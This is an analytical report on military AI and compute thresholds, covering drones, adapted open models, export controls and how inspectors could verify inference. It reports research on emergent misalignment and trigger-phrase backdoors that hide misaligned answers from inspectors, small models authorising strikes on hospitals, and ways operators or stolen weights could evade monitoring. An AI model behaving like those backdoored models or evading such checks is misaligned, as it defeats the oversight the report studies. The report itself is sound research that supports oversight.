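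Someone has to collect and label the images before the six hours of training can start. The Avengers team first used footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. When Russian forces left northern Ukraine in 2022, the models trained on that footage lost much of their value, because the new footage came from drones and showed vehicles at different angles and sizes. The ministry did not have enough people to label the drone footage, so volunteers and companies helped.

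A model's performance can drop sharply outside the conditions it was trained for, a problem Simmons-Edler and colleagues call brittleness. For example, a model trained on images from forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and more compute does not help much without desert images to train it on.

New targets also require new data. The developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles, need about a week of recordings to teach it the sound of a new weapon. Engineers then have to fit the software to the hardware. ZIR System makes a targeting module the size of a bar of soap, which takes several weeks to a month to fit to a new type of drone.

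Cheap sensors limit what a model can learn. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. Models trained on it can distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, a distinction the law of armed conflict requires.

A military that accepts more mistakes needs less data. ZIR System trained its software on publicly available data. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that developers had trained the Zaporizhzhia drone in virtual reality, where they can produce as many images as they like. So the shortage of battlefield data probably limits how well autonomous weapons distinguish their targets more than it limits who can build them.

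### Language models

The Pentagon's use of Claude, which runs in data centres, is the clearest recent example of a frontier model in military work. Anthropic does not publish Claude's training compute, but a frontier model from 2026 almost certainly took more than 1e25 FLOP to train, and quite possibly more than 1e26.

Militaries can also use much smaller models. EdgeRunner AI makes a military language model with 20 billion parameters that runs on the user's own device. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) claims that the model matches GPT-5 on a range of military tasks. The company wrote new military test sets for the comparison and concedes that small models may be worse overall, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

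Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2e24 FLOP under the 6ND approximation (6 × parameters × tokens). The true figure is probably several times lower, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. A fair guess is therefore 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP, including the pre-training of the open-weight model that the company adapted.

Small language models can run on ordinary hardware because developers can store each parameter in 4 bits, with some loss of quality. A model with 20 billion parameters then takes up 10 gigabytes. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on military decisions, ran its small models on a gaming laptop with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, as a realistic stand-in for field equipment. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) tested language models on single-board computers and suggests drones as one use. These boards draw 5 to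 25 watts, compared with 300 or more for a data-centre chip.

It is less clear which military tasks need a frontier model. Griselda, a Ukrainian system, transcribes intercepted Russian calls and extracts equipment locations from chat messages. Its founder estimates that it saves 99 per cent of the human labour. A fairly small model may be enough for work like this, but planning an operation with many interdependent steps is more likely to benefit from a large one.

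### Agents

The best public example for cyber operations is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic could see only its own side of the operation, but the example shows that attackers already use frontier models in this way. Training the model again probably took more than 1e25 FLOP.

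Directing many drones may need much less computing. Groups of six or seven V2U drones have flown in formation, and when air defences shot one down, the others took evasive action and regrouped. CSIS suspects, but can't confirm, that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings. Birds in a flock stay together by reacting to their neighbours, and software that works similarly could run on the computer each drone already carries.

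Most of the more ambitious plans have not been carried out. In 2021 the Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt announced an aircraft that would manage a swarm of up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks during flight. CSIS found no evidence that anyone has fielded it. The compute such a swarm would need is the least certain figure across the four classes. It could be close to the detector's if simple rules are enough, or close to a frontier model's if a general-purpose agent does the planning.

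### Applying the coverage test

The table shows whether a check at the European threshold of 1e25 FLOP would detect the training that each class depends on.

| Class | Examples | Likely training compute (FLOP) | Hardware in use | Confidence | Covered at 1e25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard guidance | TFL-1, Molniya, V2U | Almost none to 1e21 | Small computer on the drone | High that it is far below 1e24 | No |
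| Data fusion | Delta | 1e19 to 1e21 for the image models | Servers | Medium | No, unless it depends on a frontier language model |
| Language models | Claude, EdgeRunner 20B | 1e23 to more than 1e26 | Data centre or laptop | Medium | Only the largest |
| Agents | Claude in cyber operations, V2U groups | Probably above 1e25 for cyber; unknown for swarms | Data centre or drone | Low | Cyber agents mostly; swarms probably not |

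Coverage is worst for onboard guidance, the class that includes the weapons at the centre of the Geneva talks. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but a civilian detector trained on COCO can find people before any military trains it further, because "person" is one of the dataset's categories. A lower limit would not solve this, because inspectors would have to watch for six hours of work on a single chip, which can happen almost anywhere. Kronshtadt offers a system for retraining image models that comes in a version for tactical units in the field.

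Checks on training also miss the image models in fusion systems, for the same reason. Among language models, the European threshold covers the training of frontier models but not of a model like EdgeRunner's, which might also fall below the institute's limit. Coverage is likely to shrink as developers get more capability out of small models and ordinary computers improve. *Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that MacBooks, which are sold worldwide without restriction, can already run many advanced and potentially dangerous models.

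Checks on training come closer to covering cyber agents than other military AI systems. Cyber agents have to complete long chains of steps with few errors, and frontier models are best at this. If an operation needs a frontier model, inspectors could record the training run months before anyone uses the model in an attack. They would still miss a state that already has a copy of a sufficiently capable model.

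## Adapting an existing model for military use

A military that has a copy of a capable model can adapt it in four main ways. Its engineers can continue pre-training it on military text, fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, use it to train a smaller model, or connect it to military data and tools without changing its parameters. All four take far less compute than the developer used to train the original.

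### What each route costs

The larger version of Llama 3, which Meta released for anyone to download in 2024, has about 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule puts its pre-training compute at about 6 × 7e10 × 1.5e13 = 6.3e24 FLOP, which is above the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed limit but below the European threshold.

Suppose a defence ministry fine-tunes this model on 100 million tokens of its own text, or about 750 long books. This takes 6 × 7e10 × 1e8 = 4.2e19 FLOP, 1/150,000 of the compute used in pre-training. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would finish the fine-tuning in about 3 hours and 40 minutes, while pre-training on the same chips would take 62 years.

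Memory is a bigger obstacle than speed. During training, the chips have to store every parameter, its latest correction and some running averages, which usually take about 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, and eight H100s have only 0.64 terabytes. The ministry could add a second server or train only a small fraction of the parameters.

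The most common technique for training a few parameters is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* describes as crucial to Chinese work on Llama. A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. LoRA leaves a table W as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables:

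W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain only 262,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. The chips still run the text through the whole model and pass the errors back, but they no longer calculate how each original parameter should change. This saves about a third of the compute and most of the extra memory. For the whole model, the finished correction would take up about half a gigabyte, and anyone who has the base model could add it. A correction this small can teach a model a style or a task, but is usually less suitable for teaching it many new facts.

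To add new facts to a model, engineers can continue its pre-training on raw text such as manuals and reports. Training on ten billion tokens would take 4.2e21 FLOP, or about 15 days on the eight chips. Enough text may be harder to find than the chips, since ten billion tokens is about 75,000 books. The model can also lose some of what it learned earlier, so engineers often mix in general text.

Distillation means training a small model on the answers of a large one. If the 70-billion-parameter model generates a billion tokens of answers, that takes 1.4e20 FLOP. Training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on them takes another 4.8e19 FLOP. Almost three-quarters of the compute therefore goes into inference, which a check that covers only training would miss. The small model can run on a laptop and may do well on the tasks in its training data, but it will usually be weaker on others.

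Distillation also works without access to the large model's parameters. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this is one reason why keeping a model's parameters secret is poor protection. A copy made this way is rarely as good as the original, though it might be good enough for one military task.

The last route needs no training. In retrieval, a program searches the ministry's files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. Retrieval is particularly useful for information that changes daily, such as unit positions, because staff only have to update the files. It doesn't make the model better at reasoning. Engineers can also let the model use other software, for example to query a database or send a command to a drone.

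*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a simulated test of this approach in which drones, ground vehicles and robots guarded a military checkpoint. Researchers tried four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and added a second language model to check the output. Everything ran on an ordinary desktop computer with an eight-core processor and no AI chip, though a simulation with a handful of machines is much easier than a battle.

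| Route | What it mainly adds | Example | Compute (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training, for comparison | General ability | 15 trillion tokens | 6.3e24 | 62 years |
| Continued pre-training | Knowledge of a field | 10 billion tokens | 4.2e21 | 15 days |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | Tasks, style, some knowledge | 100 million tokens | 4.2e19 | 3.6 hours, if memory allows |
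| Fine-tuning with LoRA | Tasks and style | 100 million tokens | 2.8e19 | 2.4 hours |
| Distillation into 8 billion parameters | A smaller model for chosen tasks | 1 billion tokens | 1.9e20 | 16 hours |
| Retrieval and tools | Current information, ability to act | The ministry's files and software | No training | None |

### Chinese adaptations of Llama and DeepSeek

The best-known Chinese example is ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, report that six researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, built it on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 military dialogue records to help it process intelligence and answer questions.

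If we assume 500 tokens per record and three passes through the data, the fine-tuning took about 1.2e19 FLOP, or eight hours on one H100. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the base model was trained on one trillion tokens, which implies about 7.8e22 FLOP. Meta could have trained it even under the institute's proposed limit of 1e24 FLOP.

The researchers' claim that ChatBIT outperformed models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4 is less impressive than it sounds. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the comparison was with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, and the 90 per cent figure comes from an early claim about Vicuna. The tests used BLEU and ROUGE, which mostly count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but training on military text should help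 with questions like that.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, doubted that 100,000 records could add much. Meta had a reason to downplay the case, but Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's abilities either, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had deployed it. The paper is therefore good evidence that military researchers could adapt Llama cheaply, but it does little to show that the resulting tool was useful.

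Other Chinese researchers, at the state defence company Aviation Industry Corporation of China, used Llama 2 for electronic warfare. The language model chose a strategy for jamming enemy radar, and smaller programs adjusted the details. In the researchers' own simulation, this improved the strategy's score by 25 to 31 per cent.

By 2025 Chinese military buyers had turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period seeking tools based on its models. Reuters reporters saw a dozen such tenders and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's rival model (Taipei Times, 2025). These are small numbers for a platform that publishes about 25,000 notices a day, and tenders do not show whether the army received what it wanted to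 buy. Neither account establishes how much contractors retrained the models.

The performance claims deserve some suspicion. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Human planners working at that rate would spend 17 seconds on each scenario, so the assessments can't be very deep. The system would spend about 5 milliseconds on each, which is hardly enough time for a large language model to write a word. Conventional simulation software probably did most of the computation.

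Chinese military authors also have doubts. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at an army academy think DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small autonomous platforms and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The claim about size is puzzling because DeepSeek lists both models at 671 billion parameters, so the experts may have meant smaller derived versions. The claim about targets is more credible, since Chinese military authors generally favour military AI and had little reason to invent it.

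### American adaptations

The US company Scale AI announced Defense Llama in November 2024. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that the company spent about a year adapting Llama 3. It fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, then used human feedback to make its output match the writing style of intelligence reports. One aim was to reduce refusals, because ordinary models often declined to discuss warfare, even with officers on classified networks.

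Some military staff were already using Defense Llama on such networks, so there is better evidence of use than for ChatBIT, but the evidence of quality is no better. Scale AI's announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), contains no test results. The company advertised one of the model's answers, about which bomb to use against a building. When The Intercept (2024) showed it to weapons experts, one pointed out that the US arsenal contains no 500-pound penetrating bomb, and another called the answer "generic to the point of uselessness". Scale AI replied that the advertised image was not meant to represent what the product can do.

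According to *EdgeRunner 20B*, EdgeRunner AI built its 20-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning all the parameters of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records. The records were questions and answers that language models wrote from military documents. If a record averages 300 tokens, ten passes through the data would take at most 5.8e20 FLOP, or about two days on eight H100s. The company did more than 40 fine-tuning runs, most with only one pass.

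EdgeRunner's claim of parity with GPT-5 rests on 12 comparisons, from four military tests, each run at three settings for how long the model reasons. Its model won three, lost two and tied seven, where a tie means only that the difference could be due to chance. On the cyber operations test at the medium setting, it made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5, which counts as a tie because the test has just 142 questions. This was also the only test a human expert wrote from scratch. The other three came from a version of the process that produced the training data, although the company removed overlapping questions and had army officers check the rest.

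In August 2026, the company and the US Army's AI centre announced that they had worked together on EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model fine-tuned on Army data, including data from the Army's own chatbot. IC News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* reports the claim that error rates were up to 37 per cent lower on six new Army benchmarks, but does not name the comparison model.

Interest in adaptation goes well beyond these companies. Meta (2025) claims that dozens of companies and other organisations use Llama in work for the American military and intelligence agencies. WIRED found considerable military interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, which can run offline, according to CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). The U.S. Army also wants soldiers to be able to fine-tune models themselves, according to its *Army teams with industry to refine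 AI potential supporting command and control*.

Militaries also use closed models. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok had been released to American military staff for work ranging from market research to supply-chain management. For such office work, access to the right files may help more than further training.

These cases leave little doubt that militaries adapt general-purpose models and can do so with very little compute. How much they gain is much less certain, because most of the figures come from the developers, whose tests outsiders can't repeat.

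### How far open models trail closed ones

Fine-tuning and retrieval can't easily give a model abilities far beyond those of its base. The results a military can get from them therefore depend on the best model it can obtain, which for many militaries is an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

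The average can hide larger gaps on particular tasks. On *WARBENCH*'s military decision tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 82.2 per cent. The two small models meant for field hardware scored 38.5 and 35 per cent. A military that needs a model to run on a laptop at the front is much more than four months behind, at least until it fine-tunes that model.

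Some buyers accept a less capable model. An industry figure in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) would rather have a model that is 85 per cent as capable and works with a poor connection than GPT-5 in a data centre he can't reach. He cites Iran's attack on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain as a reason not to depend on distant servers. The start-ups he describes adapt open models for classified networks and "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI".

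Mishra and colleagues argue that general-purpose models have also made military AI affordable for smaller states that could never train their own, partly because these states can license closed models. A limit on training would affect them mainly by capping the capability of the models they can adapt.

### Rules on modified models

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the European guidelines' one-third threshold for taking on a provider's duties is 2.1e24 FLOP. To reach it, the ministry would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many as in the example.

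A modifier often doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model. The guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 1e25 FLOP if the model poses systemic risk, and a third of 1e23 FLOP if it does not. Even the lower threshold, 3.3e22 FLOP, is about eight times the compute for continued pre-training on 10 billion tokens. So all the adaptations in the table would fall outside the rule even if the AI Act did not exclude military systems.

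A threshold of this kind makes sense if modifications that use little compute usually change little. It also spares thousands of small companies from documenting every adjustment they make to a model. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's purpose has changed, and it can take only an afternoon to adapt a model from answering customer emails to ranking targets.

European, American and British regulators also have no technical way to tell whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a compute threshold, according to Ansari.

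Khlaaf and colleagues think compute thresholds are the wrong tool for military AI. They argue that AI systems differ mostly in their training data, and that governments should restrict data relevant to military intelligence and targeting. They also want developers to remove personal information from the training data of commercial models, since a military could use that information to identify and find people.

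The argument is convincing for systems like the ministry's vehicle detector, where labelled footage is scarcer than compute. But it goes too far when it treats compute as unrelated to capability, since the larger models in *WARBENCH* did far better than the small ones. Data restrictions would also do little to control footage that an army collects with its own drones.

### Whether export controls reach model weights

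Export controls can apply to a model's weights, which is another name for its parameters, but they mostly miss open-weight models. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains how the international standards work. They come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter may need a licence for a model in three situations:

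- The model counts as software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, such as a missile.
- It counts as technology "required" for a controlled item to reach its controlled performance.
- It is on no control list, but the buyer will use it for weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or for military purposes in a country under a UN arms embargo.

The first two generally do not apply to anything in the public domain, which would normally include a model that anyone can download. The third does not cover ordinary military use in China or Russia, because neither country is under a UN arms embargo. Some national rules go further.

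The ministry's adapted model is easier to classify than the general model it came from. If engineers trained it on labelled footage from a particular drone so that the drone could find tanks, they can't easily argue that they didn't specially design it. SIPRI points out that many arms producers collect and label their own data, which makes their intentions easier to establish. However, a ministry that downloads a public model and adapts it at home exports nothing. If it sends the result abroad, the authorities can't see a half-gigabyte file cross the border, so they have to rely on audits and digital forensics.

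In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. The rule did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

SIPRI suggests that states could specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. Exporters would then at least know what to look for. But states would first have to agree on which uses are unacceptable, and the Geneva talks show how difficult that is.

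### Whether tests of the original model still apply

Further training can weaken the safeguards a developer built into a model. It can also change the model's behaviour on subjects that do not appear in the new training data, as *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as giving dangerous advice or arguing that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers. On a broader set of questions, chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

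In control experiments, a model fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone can't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1 per cent of the time otherwise. An inspector who did not know the phrase would almost certainly have passed the model.

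In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues also found the effect in open models from three families, which they fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters, and when they used LoRA to train very few parameters. An extended version of the original work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of misaligned answers of up to 50 per cent.

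The effect may be easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI largely reversed it by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred good examples. They also found internal signals that distinguished misaligned models from normal ones, so developers may be able to detect the problem.

None of these experiments used military data, and all of them used deliberately bad examples. Field manuals and labelled drone images are unlike reckless medical advice, so there is no reason to expect 20 per cent of a military model's answers to go wrong. The experiments are still relevant to military models because they show that a small amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody intended to change. A good test result for the original model is therefore only weak evidence about the adapted one.

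EdgeRunner tested for side effects by comparing its adapted model with the original on general benchmarks, and the adapted model was significantly worse in only one of 18 comparisons. But these benchmarks mostly cover science, mathematics and following instructions, and the company was still preparing its tests of when the model refuses a request. One experimental run with less suitable training settings produced a model that made about six times as many errors on infantry questions as the final model.

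How often a model answers military questions is also a poor guide to whether its answers are lawful. The small models in *WARBENCH* refused at most 1.5 per cent of requests, and they frequently authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without identifying them as legally protected. A military that adapts such a model would have to test it again for compliance with the law, together with the sensors and software that it will use.

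Inspectors could check whether a deployed model is the one that was tested by comparing hashes of the two sets of parameters. A mismatch would show that the model is different but not whether it has become dangerous, and if soldiers can fine-tune models in a few hours, inspectors may need to run a new test every week. Adding retrieval or tools doesn't change the hash, so a model that passed its tests as an office assistant would still match after somebody connected it to a targeting database.

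## Checking how a model is run in a data centre

Comparing hashes shows which model file is on a server, but not whether that model wrote the answers the staff received. An operator could keep the approved file there and send the requests to a different model. To rule that out, inspectors would have to verify inference, which they could do by adapting the checks on training.

### Re-running a sample of answers

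Baker and colleagues propose repeating parts of the declared work, as inspectors would for training. The operator logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version, the settings and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices the model makes while writing. The operator also sends the inspectors a hash of each entry when logging it, so that it can't rewrite the log later. The inspectors pick a random sample of entries. A cluster that both sides trust then runs the model on the same prompts, and a program compares the new answers with the logged ones.

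Checking a sample of answers quickly exposes an operator who always uses the wrong model, but is much worse at detecting one who rarely does. If one answer in 10,000 came from another model, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999^1,000) of missing all of them.

An operator could also leave some work out of the log. To find it, inspectors would use compute accounting, as they would for training. This is hard to do accurately because, as Baker and colleagues point out, chips run at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their top speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An operator could claim to use slow software, run something faster, and use the spare time for undeclared work. It could also declare the same job twice. NVIDIA's H100 has built-in counters that track operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a hostile operator,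 because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Even when an operator is honest, running the model again often produces different answers. The main reason is that chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers, and the order can depend on how many other requests they are processing.

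The resulting differences are usually too small to matter. But occasionally two possible next tokens are almost tied, and a tiny difference determines which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer can be quite different from the original. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although it always chose the token it rated most likely. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics chip matched the first run token for token.

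Baker and colleagues list six causes of such differences and a remedy for each. For instance, the operator can convert the model's parameters to whole numbers, which chips can add in any order with the same result. Some models divide the work among specialised parts, and the choice of part for one request can depend on the other requests in the batch, so inspectors would have to repeat the whole batch. Baker and colleagues think exact replication is feasible without much new research. But it requires the operator to run its servers in a way that suits the inspectors, and a military with several kinds of chips and software may not want to do that.

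### Error rates in the 2025 and 2026 experiments

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test that tolerates small differences. It relies on a common method of choosing tokens, in which the server gives every possible token *i* the score

z_i = l_i + T × g_i

and outputs the token with the highest score. Here l_i is the model's own rating of the token, g_i is a random number generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. An inspector who has the seed can calculate the same scores. The inspector feeds in the operator's actual answer and, at each position, subtracts the score of the operator's token from the highest score. The result is zero if the tokens match and small if there was nearly a tie. If another model wrote the answer, the difference is often large.

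Because the complete answer already exists, the inspector's chips can process all its tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them one by one. An early mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, since the inspector always continues from the operator's text.

The experiment used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When the operator had secretly replaced the model with a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the test scored above 0.999 with 300 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the basic test could not reliably detect a slight increase in sampling temperature when the operator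 and the inspector used different kinds of chips.

A second version of the test needed only two tokens to detect the compressed model. It also requires the operator to record a short fingerprint of the model's internal values. But the fingerprint proves only that the model processed the text, so someone could type an answer by hand, run it through the model and pass the test.

The four faulty set-ups in the main comparison mostly resemble what a commercial provider might do by mistake or to save money. None was a fine-tuned copy like the ministry's. Such a copy should be detectable where fine-tuning has changed its answers, but detecting it might take far more than 300 tokens if it behaves like the original on most requests.

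If inspectors run a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate every day for a year, an honest operator has a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address this with a test that can run indefinitely. They designed it to catch a hacked server that leaks secrets through the wording of its output, but the statistical method applies more widely.

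Their test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Once suspicious mismatches become more common than usual, each further mismatch raises the score and each clean answer lowers it. The alarm goes off if the score reaches 200. The researchers set the steps so that an honest server's score does not rise on average, so it has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of ever setting off the alarm. They allow another 0.5 per cent for errors in measuring the usual rate of mismatches, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts.

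In tests on four models, honest re-runs differed in 0.40 to 1.75 per cent of tokens and in 41 to 87 per cent of whole answers, so an inspector who demanded identical answers would accuse almost everyone. The new test raised no alarms on honest traffic. An earlier rule that judged each token separately raised an alarm in at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers, although its designers had not specified how to combine tokens over time. The new test caught every stream with a simple form of tampering, usually within 6 to 14 answers. It did much worse against a subtler form, catching every stream in only three of 12 settings.

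Mathematical proofs could replace re-running. The operator's computer produces a proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, and the inspector can check it without having the model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, running Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters once and proving a sample of the calculation took about 13.9 hours, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. Such a slow run might be acceptable for an occasional spot check, but not for routine use.

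### One headquarters

These tests need few tokens, so they would work on a small deployment once inspectors know about it. Finding it is the harder part. Suppose a military headquarters runs the company's 100-billion-parameter model for 1,000 staff, and each person uses 100,000 tokens a day, counting what the model reads and what it writes. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes

1,000 × 1e5 × 2 × 1e11 = 2e19 FLOP a day

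Chips running a model to answer questions spend much of their time waiting, so we can assume they run at 10 per cent of their top speed. An H100 then performs about 8.6e18 operations a day, and the headquarters needs two to three chips. If everyone uses the model during the same eight hours, the headquarters needs seven.

Memory sets the minimum number of chips, because it has to hold all of a model's parameters even if the model uses only some of them for each token. At 2 bytes each, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which fills most of the memory of three H100s before the model has processed any text. The headquarters would probably buy a standard server with eight chips, and a targeting cell of 50 people would need nearly the same hardware. Even a model with a trillion parameters fits on one such server if each parameter is stored in 4 bits.

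Verification proposals mostly deal with thousands of chips. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, a 1 per cent measurement error is 100 chips, enough for 12 such headquarters. One headquarters would also have to run the model for about 1,600 years to use as much compute as training did.

Lowering the limit enough to cover a single server would affect ordinary consumers. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards match the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 24 cards would match this server's. Scher and Thiergart think controlling nearly all the relevant chips would be very difficult even if a model needed more than 64 advanced chips to run, and likely infeasible if it ran on consumer hardware.

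AI use by a whole armed force would be easier to notice. A million staff with the same habits would need about 2,300 chips, which is within the range that Baker and colleagues consider. Inspectors would therefore be much more likely to find routine office use across an entire military than use by the small group that selects targets.

### Keeping the weights on monitored chips

Inspectors may not need to find the server by its size if they can control where the model runs. Baker and colleagues think two of the six kinds of evidence described earlier, network taps and security features in the chips, might work for small deployments of a frontier model.

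The developer would encrypt the weights where it trains the model, and only approved chips would hold the keys to decrypt them. These chips would start only with approved system software, which would record every job. Taps on the network could help confirm that nobody sends out an unencrypted copy. Any use of the model would then leave a record, whether it ran on eight chips or 8,000.

Power sensors don't provide a comparable check, because a small deployment can fall within their margin of error. Whistleblower programmes and interviews probably wouldn't help much either, because a few trusted technicians can run one server.

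Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter version in which the weights never leave the data centre where the developer trained the model, so inspectors would have to watch only that site. They estimate that this version would take one to five years to develop, and they warn that its security would have to hold against insiders from the country that runs the data centre. Militaries that don't want to depend on distant servers would object to it. Scher and Thiergart also suggest that, if nearly all AI chips had secure controls, an international authority could restrict those chips to running models it had approved.

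Containment fails permanently once a usable copy of a model escapes. A server can't prevent this by blocking all outgoing data, because it has to send answers. The detection system in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model through those answers from about one day to more than 200 days, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent.

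The chips are probably the weaker point, since the military would have them in its own building. Baker and colleagues mention that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Even perfectly secure chips would not help with open-weight models, which anyone may already have copied, or with the small models that run on the weapons themselves. Containment is therefore mainly an option for future closed models whose developers adopt it before releasing the first copy.

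### Target lists and logistics plans

If all these checks work, inspectors know that the headquarters ran only the approved model, on known chips, with every request in the log. That is excellent coverage of the model's use, but inspectors still don't know whether the staff used it to choose targets.

A logistics officer might ask a model which of five bridges can carry a 40-tonne vehicle to plan a route for the army's own trucks, and a targeting officer might ask the same question to decide which bridge to destroy. The model, the settings and the answer are identical in both cases, and so is everything else that the tests above compare. These tests fail on specificity because Karvonen and colleagues designed their method to establish whether the declared process produced an answer, not what anyone wanted the answer for.

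Reading the log would often show what the model is being used for. If the next request is to rank the bridges by how badly their loss would hurt the enemy, the purpose is fairly clear. But the same log may contain the positions of the army's own units, the names of informants and next week's plans. No military would let a rival's inspectors read it, and many would hesitate to keep such a log at all. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, because inspections there could leak secrets. A headquarters that needs its server on site can't follow this advice.

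Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the log would cost around 0.01 per cent as much as running the model. To reduce the danger of leaks, they suggest deleting logs after a few days or letting the owners of the data keep them. They also suggest that organisations with little data could be exempt from checks and instead assert that they comply. The headquarters might well qualify, and inspectors would then have to rely on its own assertion.

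### How far confidential computing could help

Confidential computing could reduce the conflict, because the inspectors' test could read the log on a secure chip and release only a signed yes or no. The military can inspect the program that runs the test and limit how much information leaves the chip, but it may not be shown the test questions, because it could then learn to evade them.

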